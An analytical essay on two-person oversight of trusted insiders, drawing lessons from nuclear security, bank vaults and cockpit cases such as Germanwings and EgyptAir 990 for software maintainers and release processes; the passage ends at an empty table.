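# Two-person oversight of trusted insiders: what cockpits and other high-risk work can teach software projects

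## Trusted insiders and the purpose of a second person

Two-person oversight means that a second authorised person must be present, or must agree, before one person can do something that might cause serious harm. Airlines have used it in cockpits, air forces in missile launch centres and banks at their vaults. It guards against trusted insiders, people whose role lets them do harm without breaking in. An airline pilot can crash an aircraft with the same controls that land it. A missile officer works every shift beside the equipment that launches the weapon. A software maintainer, who has authority to accept changes to a program or publish new versions, can put harmful code on every computer that installs the next version.

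Defences against outsiders do little to stop trusted insiders, who need their access to do their jobs. In 1984, after India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had ordered a crackdown on Sikh separatists and received death threats, officials posted extra security staff at her house. Two of her bodyguards killed her that October. The officer in charge said afterwards that the plan had been to prevent an attack from outside. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) retells the case and cites a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts.

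Screening helps, but people change after they pass it. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee of a nuclear plant in Podolsk, Russia, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. In *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, an interview with the university's news service, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan compares background checks to snapshots rather than portraits. He adds that an insider attack is improbable on any given day but highly probable over a long enough time.

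Organisations that pair trusted insiders with a second person have decades of experience, some of it discouraging. Software projects need to know which features of that supervised work carry over to maintainers and to contributors (people who propose changes to a program but cannot accept them), and how much labour and delay they would add.

### How an insider becomes dangerous

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance for nuclear plants, lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020): access to places and systems, authority over tasks and other staff, and knowledge of how the defences work. One of these can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who seldom enters the plant could still issue a counterfeit order for a delivery to an outside address. An insider can also choose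 when to act, or split the act into small steps and wait after each one to see whether anybody reacts.

A trusted insider's powers can do harm through malice, stolen identity, coercion, error or incapacity. A control that stops one of these may be useless against another.

A malicious insider means to do harm, and the IAEA names money, ideology, revenge and ego among the motives. Intent can be hard to classify, though. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to its weak security and earn a reward. Bunn and Sagan class him as misguided rather than malicious. He would probably have passed a loyalty check, but a competent colleague at the next desk would have had reason to stop him whatever his motive.

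An outsider can also act under an insider's stolen identity, and the insider may not know. This happened to several software projects in 2026. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes how attackers used one compromised account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to spread password-stealing software across hundreds of packages. In November, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026), intruders used maintainers' accounts to publish harmful versions of two programs. A stronger login would hinder such thieves but not a dishonest maintainer, who logs in properly. Colleagues may be unable to tell the two apart. Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on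 Radar* (2026) that when someone uses valid credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. Booth would also count AI agents that operate inside a company's systems as insiders.

Coercion can turn a loyal insider against the organisation. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves dressed as policemen came to the managers' homes, kidnapped their families and blackmailed both managers into helping. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. The two-manager rule made the crime harder because the gang had to seize two households instead of one, but it couldn't protect the bank from a gang willing to do that.

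Mistakes are more common than sabotage. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates negligence, where people know the rule and ignore it, from accidents, such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address. Bunn and Sagan quote an American security expert who thinks careless insiders are a greater threat than malicious ones. The greater frequency of mistakes supports this view, though it is one practitioner's judgement and not based on a count.

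An incapacitated insider does harm by leaving a job undone. A pilot may faint at the controls. A maintainer may fall ill or stop answering messages while a program that thousands of firms run has a known flaw. A colleague who can do the whole job alone helps in these cases, but an organisation worried about malice would prefer that no one have that ability.

### What the second person does

A second person can address these dangers by withholding a needed approval, noticing a harmful act, stepping in to stop it, or deterring it by being present.

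Withholding approval is the most robust protection a second person can offer. In the launch centre of an American Minuteman missile, the two keys are too far apart for one officer to turn both, so the second officer can stop the first from acting alone by doing nothing, and need not be observant or quick. Similarly, if publishing a program requires two people's approval, a thief with one stolen password cannot publish it alone. But if the second person approves whatever arrives, the first can in effect act alone.

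Noticing is far more demanding. A two-person rule requires that at least two authorised people always be involved in a given action or present in a given place. The IAEA expects both of them to have an unobstructed view of each other and of the nuclear material, and enough technical training to recognise a wrong procedure. They must then judge correctly what they have seen and report it in time for others to prevent a theft. A second person without that training meets the required headcount but may watch the whole theft without understanding it. Long friendship can also make people less attentive, so the IAEA advises managers to rotate the pairs.

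How hard it is to intervene depends on whether the insider is violent. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up when challenged, and advises responding to a violent one as to an outside attacker. Intervention also requires physical access. On Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015, the captain was locked out of the cockpit when his co-pilot flew the aircraft into the ground. In computer systems, the difficulty is having enough time to react, because an insider whose credentials already give access to everything meets few barriers that would slow them down. For such systems, the IAEA emphasizes prevention, detection and response rather than delay.

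A second person can deter an insider from attempting anything in the first place. The IAEA reasons that a non-violent insider might risk the act being detected but probably wouldn't risk being identified, and a witness in the room makes identification very likely. This matters to people who weigh consequences and expect to live with them. It does nothing to prevent a mistake or a fainting fit, and little to stop a manager whose family is being held hostage or a thief using a stolen account from another country. The size of the effect is unknown because attempts that never happened leave no record.

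### Spare people and joint control

Organisations add people for two opposite reasons, and people call both "redundancy". The first is to provide spares, who can each do the job alone. If two nurses have keys to the same medicine cupboard, one can open it when the other is ill. The second is to create joint control, where nobody can act alone, as when the cupboard has two locks and each nurse holds the key to one. Spares protect against incapacity, but each extra key-holder is another person who might abuse their access, make a mistake or lose the key. Joint control protects against a wrongdoer acting alone, but work stops whenever either person is missing.

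A missile crew works under joint control, so no member can launch alone. In an airliner, each pilot is a backup for the other. Either can fly alone, which protects the passengers if one faints, but also means that either can put the nose down without the other's consent. The second pilot can deter a dangerous act, or notice it and step in, but can't prevent it by withholding approval. Anyone who proposes to copy the cockpit elsewhere should know that it doesn't provide joint control.

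After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites, and researchers disagreed about the danger of adding them. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra security staff can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, granted that a larger force is more likely to include someone working with the attackers, but argued that a small force may have too few people to run a two-person rule at all. A single traitor also matters less in a larger force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight is four against four, but one traitor among twenty guards makes little difference. Bunn conceded that there was no public data on how strong Sagan's effects are in real guard forces, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks.

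Sagan worried partly about how people behave when they know they aren't working alone. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists three mechanisms from his work. In common-mode failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. In social loafing, which Sagan calls "shirking", people make less effort when they know someone else is also checking. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a growing guard force supported two of Sagan's hypotheses, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

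Something close to loafing happened before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas, in which Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, killed thirteen people. Two offices of an FBI-run counter-terrorism task force each believed the other was monitoring his messages, but neither was. Bunn and Sagan attribute this more to bad information systems and misunderstanding than to idleness, but having a second office involved had made it easier for both to stop watching.

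Joint control has a different weakness, because the two people can agree to do wrong. The two bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi acted together. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about a tenth were conspiracies. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

### How a program reaches its users

Tidetable is a hypothetical free software library that calculates the times of high and low tide. Makers of sailing apps build it into their products. Ines and Tomas maintain it. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, is on GitHub with a record of every past change.

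Wen, who writes one of the sailing apps, finds that the library gives the wrong times for one harbour. As a contributor, Wen can copy the source, correct it and send the correction back as a proposed change. GitHub calls this a pull request and displays it as lines added and removed. Tomas reads the change before accepting it. This reading by someone other than the author is called code review. Tomas asks for a test, Wen writes one, and Tomas merges the change into the main copy of the source.

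Users still have the old version. Ines now runs the build, an automatic process that turns source code into files a computer can install or run. The packaged result is a release, say version 2.4.1. She uploads it to a package registry, a service where developers download releases. The best-known registries are npm, for the programming language JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. App makers get the new version there, often with tools that download it automatically.

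A second person looked at Wen's correction, but only Ines looked at the release. If she or someone with her password secretly adds a line to the files before uploading them, the public source will look normal and Tomas will have nothing to review. Something very similar happened to OVHcloud, a French cloud-computing company. In *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, Kovacs (2026) reports that a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the finished release files of one of the company's tools with a program that steals secrets. Researchers found that the account had been compromised in March, months before the report in October. A rule that two people must approve every merge would not have applied to the swap.

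Ines can also merge her own changes without asking Tomas, unless the project has set GitHub to prevent it. Like two pilots, each can do the job without the other, so an attacker needs only one of their accounts. Wen's position is safer for everyone else because somebody must accept each of Wen's changes. That may not last, since projects promote contributors who do good work. The person behind the xz backdoor, which came to light in 2024, gained a maintainer's powers that way.

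Software gives a second person some advantages that a cockpit does not. Tomas can spend a day reviewing a change if he needs to, and the hosting site can block a merge until another account approves it. But he cannot see Ines at work, and the approval may not come from a second person, since one attacker may control both accounts. Joint control can also delay urgent repairs when there are only two maintainers. If someone reports a dangerous flaw in Tidetable while Tomas is at sea, a strict two-person rule stops Ines from publishing the repair until he gets back.

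## What a second pilot has and has not stopped

Two pilots fly an airliner and divide the work. The pilot flying steers the aircraft or sets the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually handles the radio, watches the instruments and the other pilot's actions, and challenges anything that looks wrong. Either pilot can take either role, regardless of rank. On the Germanwings flight that crashed in 2015, the co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring. Both seats have working controls, so either pilot can take over without the other's help. Checklists and standard procedures make monitoring easier because each pilot knows what the other should do next.

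This arrangement is mainly a defence against error and incapacity. A second pilot can correct a mistake, or land the aircraft if the first one collapses, and aviation doctors count on that when they decide who is fit to fly. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, explains the reasoning in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), its report on the Germanwings crash. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, derives a "1% rule" for pilots' health in four steps:

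- ICAO starts from an acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷ per flying hour, or one fatal accident in ten million hours. It allots a tenth of that to pilot failure, and a tenth of the pilots' share to medical incapacity, which leaves 10⁻⁹.
- Incapacity matters most in the critical phases of a flight, which take up at most a tenth of it. The tolerable rate therefore rises tenfold, to 10⁻⁸.
- A second pilot fails to take over at most once in a hundred times (simulator studies measured 0.25 per cent). The tolerable rate rises a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶ per hour.
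- A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a pilot may carry a risk of incapacity of about 10⁻², or 1 per cent, a year.

In this calculation, a second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of a hundred. That protection can disappear when a pilot is determined to crash, because such a pilot may resist a colleague or wait for the colleague to leave. The BEA therefore argued that doctors should aim for a 0.01 per cent risk, instead of 1 per cent, of missing a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash, though it conceded that this might be hard to achieve.

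Second pilots have coped well with colleagues who were ill but not trying to crash. The BEA lists several cases. In 1996 a British Airways first officer said he was frightened of the altitude, and the captain diverted to Lyon. In 2008 an Air Canada captain decided that his belligerent co-pilot was in effect incapacitated, and landed at Shannon. In 2012 a JetBlue captain began talking incoherently about religion after leaving New York, then walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain from the cabin, asked passengers to restrain the sick man when he tried to return, and landed in Texas. None of the three sick pilots put the aircraft into a dive, so their colleagues had time to plan.

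### Six airliner cases

Deliberate crashes are much rarer. For *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, Kenedi and colleagues (2016) searched three databases of medical and psychological research, then Google, accident investigators' records and aviation safety websites, up to 17 April 2015. They left out military suicide missions and organised terrorism, including the attacks of September 2001. They found 65 pilots who had killed only themselves and 18 homicide-suicides, in which 732 people died. Pilots were responsible for 13 of the homicide-suicides and passengers for the other five. Six of the 13 pilots were flying passenger airliners, and in five of those six cases the dive began after the other pilot had left the cockpit.

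Six cases are too few to show how much safer a second pilot makes a flight. Kenedi and colleagues warn that their samples are too small for significant conclusions, and they label three of the six cases only "probable". The count of five pilots alone in the cockpit is also uncertain. Kenedi and colleagues place the co-pilot outside the locked cockpit in a 1994 Royal Air Maroc crash that killed 44 people, but the BEA says he was inside and unable to counter the captain's actions. If the BEA is right, the count falls to four. The list may also over-represent pilots who were alone, because investigators can more easily recognise a deliberate crash when only one person could have moved the controls.

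Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. If one pilot were alone for a twentieth of a typical flight and deliberate crashes began at random moments, the chance that at least four out of six would begin with a pilot alone would be below one in ten thousand. These pilots probably chose to act when they were alone. That suggests a colleague's presence made them hold back, but it doesn't show that they would have given up if the colleague had stayed.

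Kenedi and colleagues also cite a study by Bills and colleagues of private flying, in which the odds of suicide were 34.8 per cent lower when a second person was present. But a pilot who plans to die may prefer to fly alone, so the lower odds don't necessarily mean that the second person prevented any suicides.

### When a colleague fought for the controls

On 9 February 1982 a Japan Air Lines DC-8 was 164 feet up on its final approach to Tokyo when the captain switched off the autopilot. He pushed the control column forward, cut the thrust and put two of the engines into reverse. The first officer pulled back on his own column, and he and the flight engineer struggled to restrain the captain. The aircraft hit the sea 510 metres short of the runway. Twenty-four people died and 147 survived, including the captain, who had schizophrenia.

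Kenedi and colleagues credit the crew with saving those 147 lives. According to the BEA, however, the co-pilot couldn't raise the nose because the captain was pushing forward with both hands. Both accounts may be right, since the crew's resistance didn't stop the descent but could have made it less steep. The aircraft was also already low and about to land, which probably helped people survive, and nobody can say how many would have died if the crew had done nothing.

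On EgyptAir flight 990, the captain had to get back to his seat before he could intervene as the second pilot. The Boeing 767 left New York for Cairo on 31 October 1999 with 217 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight's last minutes in *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002). The captain went to the toilet, leaving a relief first officer alone at the controls. About a minute and a half later, the first officer disconnected the autopilot, and nine seconds after that the nose dropped sharply.

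The captain returned about twelve seconds into the dive and asked what was happening. He pulled his control column back while the first officer pushed the other one forward, and the two elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, moved in opposite directions. The first officer cut the fuel to both engines. The captain pushed the throttles forward, got no response, and asked the first officer whether he had shut the engines down. The captain was still asking him to pull when the recorders lost power, about half a minute after the captain's return. The aircraft climbed briefly, then fell into the Atlantic. In the NTSB's simulations, a pilot could recover from the dive, but only if nobody was pushing the other column forward.

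American and Egyptian investigators never agreed on the cause. The NTSB blamed the relief first officer's handling of the controls but reached no conclusion about his reasons. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority, in its *Report of Investigation of Accident*, denied that he had dived on purpose. It pointed to sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the elevator controls, and suggested that he might have been avoiding another object in the sky. It conceded that it could not reach a definitive conclusion. The American case is stronger because no mechanical failure that the NTSB examined would have produced the recorded movements, and a faulty elevator would not explain why the first officer ignored the captain's questions.

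A crash in China may be a worse failure of the second-pilot safeguard, because the pilot responsible may not have waited to be alone. China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737, was cruising at 29,000 feet on 21 March 2022 when it dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people aboard. In spring 2026 the NTSB released data from its flight recorder in response to a freedom-of-information request. According to KEYT, the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position at the same moment. Jeff Guzzetti, a former US accident investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the aircraft dived almost immediately and rolled through at least one full turn. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash.

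A pilot has to lift each fuel lever before moving it, so an accidental shutdown is unlikely. During the descent the control wheel turned back and forth, which experts quoted in Particle.news' *NTSB Data Points to Fuel Cutoff and Possible Cockpit Struggle* interpret as a sign of a struggle. The Fliegerfaust blog post *China Eastern MU5735* says three pilots were on the flight deck and describes one control column moving forward into the dive while someone tried to recover. These interpretations are plausible but unproven. A single pilot correcting a roll might also turn the wheel both ways, and the released data don't show who was holding it or whether all three pilots were there when the fuel stopped. China had published no final report when the data came out, and Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) says the authorities cited national security.

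### Behind the locked door

After the September 2001 attacks, regulators required airliners to have cockpit doors that resist gunfire and forced entry. The doors protect pilots from hijackers, but they can shut out a pilot who has gone to the toilet.

On 29 November 2013 the first officer of LAM Mozambique flight 470 left the captain alone at 38,000 feet. FlightGlobal reports that the cockpit recording captured the sound of the autopilot's target altitude being turned down in three steps, to 4,288, 1,888 and 592 feet. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the first officer came back and knocked several times without an answer while the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute. At that rate the descent took about six minutes. All 33 people aboard died. Company procedures should have prevented anyone from being alone in the cockpit, and the Aviation Safety Network notes that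 investigators listed the crew's failure to follow them as a contributing factor.

The BEA reconstructed the Germanwings crash in more detail. The Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard.

| Time (UTC), 24 March 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | The captain opens the cockpit door to leave. It closes three seconds later. |
| 9:30:53 | The co-pilot turns the target altitude down from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the aircraft starts to descend. |
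| 9:33:47 | At 30,000 feet, a controller in Marseille asks the crew what altitude they have clearance for. Nobody answers. |
| 9:34:31 | Someone outside the door asks to come in, and a buzzer sounds in the cockpit for one second. |
| 9:35:04 | The cabin makes the first of four calls on the interphone, at about 25,000 feet. |
| 9:35:32 | Knocking on the door begins. |
| 9:37:13 | A muffled voice asks the co-pilot to open the door. |
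| 9:38:38 | French air defence makes the first of three radio calls. |
| 9:39:30 | Someone starts to strike the door violently. |
| 9:40:41 | An automatic warning tells the pilot to pull up. |
| 9:41:06 | The aircraft hits a mountainside in the French Alps. |

If the captain sounded the buzzer, he had noticed that something was wrong at least six and a half minutes before impact. The autopilot and engines were working normally, so he could have ended the descent within seconds of reaching his seat.

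The lock let a conscious pilot in the cockpit keep a colleague out. A crew member who wanted to enter typed a code on a keypad, which sounded the buzzer. The pilot could then unlock the door, do nothing, or move a switch to LOCK, which disabled the keypad for five minutes. A separate emergency code, meant for when both pilots were unconscious, sounded the buzzer for fifteen seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds, but a pilot who was awake could cancel it with the same switch.

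The BEA considered other designs, such as a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key that the departing pilot would carry, and a secure area large enough to include a toilet. It recommended none of them. Each would have weakened the door against hijackers or added cost for little or no gain in security, and the BEA judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat.

On the flight out to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was away from the cockpit, the co-pilot repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet. Controllers had already told the crew to descend, so the aircraft's path looked normal, and he restored a normal setting shortly before the captain returned. The BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal, the kind of small first step that the IAEA warns of. On the way back, the captain left to use the toilet, and the co-pilot began the real descent less than half a minute after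 the door closed. The captain's presence may well have deterred him until then.

### Time to notice and time to act

A second pilot who cannot withhold approval has to win a race. The pilot must notice the danger, reach the controls and correct the aircraft's path before correction becomes impossible:

time to notice + time to reach the controls + time to correct < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the dangerous act to the last moment a correction would still work, which comes before the crash. On the Japan Air Lines flight, the first officer was already in his seat and reacted at once, but the aircraft was only 164 feet up. The EgyptAir captain had more height and needed about twelve seconds to return, but his correction failed because another pilot was working against it. Unlike an unconscious colleague, a hostile one can prolong the time to correct indefinitely. In the Germanwings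 case, the harm took ten minutes, far longer than a pilot needs to level an aircraft, but the captain could not reach the controls.

More attentive colleagues would therefore have made little difference in these crashes. The Germanwings captain needed a way into the cockpit, and the EgyptAir captain needed to be in his seat when the dive began. On the China Eastern flight, even being seated may not have been enough, because moving two fuel switches takes only a moment and, by Fliegerfaust's count, the plane lost electrical power just 23 seconds after the cutoff.

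Slowing the harm would help as much as speeding up the response, but aircraft designers can only go so far. A pilot may need to shut down a burning engine or descend at once after a loss of cabin pressure. Requiring a colleague's consent for every such action would protect against a malicious pilot, but the delay would endanger passengers when an honest pilot was handling an emergency.

### Checks from outside the cockpit

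Since a colleague may not be able to act in time, airlines and regulators also try to keep unfit pilots off the aircraft, mainly through medical certification. At his age, the Germanwings co-pilot needed a new certificate every twelve months, and had to stop flying and see an aviation doctor if his health worsened in between. According to the BEA, he had suffered a severe depression in 2008 and 2009. After that, he held a certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. The doctors who examined him each year knew his history and saw no sign of a relapse.

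His last examination was in July 2014, and he began to show symptoms that December. By March 2015, a private doctor had suspected psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, and a psychiatrist had prescribed antidepressants. Doctors had also signed him off work, including for the day of the crash, but he did not give the airline all their certificates. None of the doctors alerted the authorities. Under German law, they faced up to a year in prison for breaking confidentiality, and the exception for "imminent danger" was too general for them to tell easily when it applied.

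The system therefore relied on the co-pilot to report himself, and he had financial reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his insurance would have paid a single sum of €58,799 and nothing towards his lost income. Many other pilots have made similar choices. The BEA cites a US advisory service that took calls between 1992 and 1997 from 1,200 pilots with diagnosed depression whose doctors had advised medication. About 60 per cent said they would refuse it and keep flying, and about 15 per cent said they would take it without telling the regulator. Pilots who phone for advice may not be typical, but these callers already knew they were ill.

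Stricter testing would probably not solve this. Most specialists the BEA consulted thought that extensive psychiatric tests for every pilot would be ineffective, since sudden psychosis is impossible to predict and a patient can hide symptoms. Reducing what pilots lose by reporting illness looks more promising. The French power company EDF offers nuclear plant workers who become unfit another post at the same salary, and its doctors told the BEA that employees feel free to report illness. Some countries also let pilots fly on approved antidepressants under supervision. An Australian study compared 481 holders of aviation medical certificates who took antidepressants with a matched group. The medicated group had 18 accidents and the matched group had 15, a difference that was not statistically significant.

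Peer support is another check that comes before the harm. Pilots volunteer to take confidential calls from colleagues in trouble, and one German programme, Mayday, helps 300 to 400 pilots a year. The BEA found no record that the co-pilot had sought such help. It could not establish how well these programmes work, partly because the calls are confidential.

None of the colleagues who flew with him reported a concern either, though in his last three months he flew on 35 days and had six documented periods of sickness. Two airline pilots may fly together only a few times, so neither is likely to notice the other gradually getting worse. Rotating pairs, as the IAEA advises at nuclear sites, has this drawback on an airline's scale.

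Air traffic controllers can notice a dangerous descent as it happens, but they cannot take over the aircraft. The Marseille centre first called the Germanwings crew about the plane's altitude nearly three minutes after the descent began, and made eleven calls in all. The Airbus was transmitting the altitude the co-pilot had selected, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. If they had seen the setting of 100 feet, they might have raised the alarm sooner, though they could still only have asked the co-pilot to change it. The air force ordered a fighter to take off at 9:41, the minute of the impact.

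Flight recorders help only after the harm is done. They are unlikely to deter a pilot who expects to die, and someone in the cockpit may be able to disable them. Both recorders on SilkAir flight 185 stopped before the aircraft dived into an Indonesian river in 1997, killing 104 people. Kenedi and colleagues recount that the NTSB suggested the captain had switched them off, while the Indonesian authorities could not determine a cause.

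Recordings can help prevent a later crash, but investigators also need to learn about the pilot's life. *Commercial Aircraft-Assisted Suicide Accident Investigations Re-Visited* (2023) compares the official reports on the SilkAir, EgyptAir, LAM and Germanwings crashes. Only the Germanwings report contained full medical and psychosocial histories. Its recommendations dealt with psychiatric follow-up and support for pilots, whereas those after the LAM crash were mostly about technical operation and aircraft tracking. European regulators had already recommended, three days after the Germanwings crash, that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times.

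## The decision to require two people in the cockpit

When one of two pilots goes to the toilet, an airline can let the other fly alone for a few minutes or have a member of the cabin crew stay in the cockpit until the first pilot returns. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has changed its advice on this twice since the Germanwings crash. The debate is about the benefits and drawbacks of having a second person in the cockpit who cannot fly the plane.

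Some airlines sent cabin crew into the cockpit long before the crash, because after the September 2001 attacks someone had to check who was outside the door while the pilot stayed in the seat. Cameras later made this unnecessary, but a number of airlines on both sides of the Atlantic kept the practice, according to EASA's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*. By March 2015 it was already mandatory in the United States, according to Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015).

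### How the advice changed

EASA published the first version of its advice, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), on 27 March, three days after the crash. It was temporary and, like every later version, not binding. EASA advised airlines to reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit, then either keep two authorised people inside at all times or take "other equivalent mitigating measures". Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, announced a two-person rule the same day. Reuters called this a swift reversal, because Lufthansa's chief executive had said no such change was needed.

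A task force of 14 senior people from airlines, crew associations, medicine and government reviewed the advice and, in July 2015, recommended keeping the practice and evaluating it after a year. Neither EASA nor the American regulator knew of any incident caused by cabin crew in the cockpit. That was mildly reassuring, though brief distractions are seldom reported. The task force also gave weight to public confidence. Its main concern was sabotage by someone alone in the cockpit, and FlightGlobal reported at the time that EASA thought having a second person there would sufficiently reduce that risk.

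The evaluation was an online survey that ran from January to March 2016. EASA's summary of the results (2016) lists 3,784 participants from 56 countries. Individual pilots gave 86 per cent of the answers, and their views matched those of their unions. So that pilots would not dominate the results, EASA also analysed a smaller group made up of all 87 airlines and other commercial operators, 22 national authorities and 65 trade associations, plus samples of 50 pilots, 35 cabin crew and 9 other people.

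Of these 268 respondents, 165 (62 per cent) did not think the recommended measures were effective and appropriate, 81 (30 per cent) did, and 22 had no opinion. EASA warned that the respondents might not represent the industry. The survey also collected opinions and did not measure whether flights had become safer. Many respondents preferred other remedies, above all better medical and psychological checks and peer support. Some wanted a toilet inside the cockpit, a third pilot or an open door.

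Pilots also objected to how EASA had reached its decision. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, complained in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measures taken after the crash were not based on a thorough assessment of threats and risks. The criticism was fair, since EASA had issued its advice within three days of the crash.

On 21 July 2016 EASA replaced the recommendation with one that left the choice to each airline. Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, reproduces the text and calls it "kind of loose". Before deciding whether a pilot could be alone, an airline was to consider its psychological and security screening, the turnover among its pilots, their access to psychological support, and its managers' ability to reduce psychological and social risks. All four relate to whether a pilot might want to crash, and none would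 help an airline estimate the chance of a pilot having a seizure.

German airlines dropped the practice the following year. Their trade association, the BDL, announced on 28 April 2017 that an evaluation had found no security benefit and some new risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). The airlines promised closer attention to pilots' mental health instead.

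Australia followed in 2018. After the Germanwings crash, its airlines had agreed with the government to keep two people in the cockpit of aircraft with more than 50 seats. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), the national regulator, then told each airline to decide for itself whether to continue the practice, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice*.

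### What airlines said it cost

The BDL's main worry was that opening the cockpit door more often, and letting more people inside, would make it easier for terrorists or criminals to force their way in. DW reports that the BDL counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931, compared with four pilot suicides.

These totals do not settle the matter. Most of that period came before airliners had reinforced doors, and the BDL did not say how many hijackers got in while crew members were changing places. Its count of pilot suicides is also lower than the six confirmed or probable cases that Kenedi and colleagues found on passenger airliners. To compare the two dangers properly, an airline would need to know how much a few extra seconds with the door open raise the risk of a hijacking, and how much a second person lowers the risk of a crash.

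The concern about doors is still reasonable. A pilot's toilet break requires the door to open twice even without an attendant. If the pilot and attendant change places together, each opening lasts longer, and if they go through separately, the door opens more often. The airline SWISS cited both effects when it dropped the practice, according to 50SKYSHADES's *SWISS two persons in the cockpit rule to be abolished*. An attendant waiting outside also shows passengers that the door is about to open. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that German airlines worried about openings becoming predictable.

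The BDL's point about wider access is harder to judge, because it depends on how many extra people may enter and how likely any of them is to do harm. The task force found that some airlines had already taken precautions by giving crew additional security screening or excluding temporary staff from the job.

Australian airlines had more everyday objections. An attendant might distract the pilot or bump a switch, and was not available to passengers while in the cockpit. The job could also be stressful, and an attendant who did not understand the pilot's procedures might overreact. For example, a pilot who descends steeply after a loss of cabin pressure is doing the right thing, but an attendant might think the pilot is trying to crash.

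In their assessments, the airlines also found that the practice did not reduce risk any further and had little deterrent effect, though they accepted that it might help if the remaining pilot fell ill. CASA judged that the new risks outweighed this benefit, as the Flight Safety Foundation reports, but did not quantify either.

### The Lufthansa flight to Seville

On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 199 passengers and six crew. Almost immediately after the captain left the cockpit to use the toilet, the first officer had a seizure, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation*. *Single Pilot Operations?*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), attributes the seizure to an undiagnosed neurological condition. A medical examiner cannot take account of a condition nobody has found, and the psychological screening that German airlines had promised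 was aimed at a different problem.

*A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024* describes an incident in which nobody outside the cockpit knew that anything was wrong. Eight minutes after leaving the cockpit, the captain tried to return, but his normal door code failed several times and no one answered the intercom. He then entered the emergency code, but the first officer managed to open the door by hand before the code unlocked it. The first officer had been alone for eleven minutes and looked ill. The captain diverted to Madrid, where the first officer went to hospital.

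The autopilot kept the aircraft stable throughout. But the first officer had unintentionally operated some of the controls, according to the Spanish investigators' report described in *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* (Stambaugh, 2025). One of those movements could have disconnected the autopilot.

For the first eight of the eleven minutes, the captain didn't know anything was wrong and so had no reason to use a code. An attendant in the cockpit could have seen the seizure begin, called the cabin and opened the door, and the captain might have been back in his seat within a minute or two. Lufthansa had once required a cabin crew member to be there, but AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* notes that the airline later changed the procedure. The Spanish investigators recommended further study of the risk of leaving one pilot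 alone behind a locked door.

### Why EASA changed its mind

The common description of the two-person rule as a hasty reaction that airlines tried and then abandoned fits Germany, but not the whole industry. EASA never made the practice compulsory, and in 2016 it left airlines free to continue, which some European airlines did. The practice is mandatory in the United States, China and Japan. On 18 May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended two authorised people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach.

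| Date of EASA's advice | Preferred arrangement | When an airline may leave a pilot alone |
|---|---|---|
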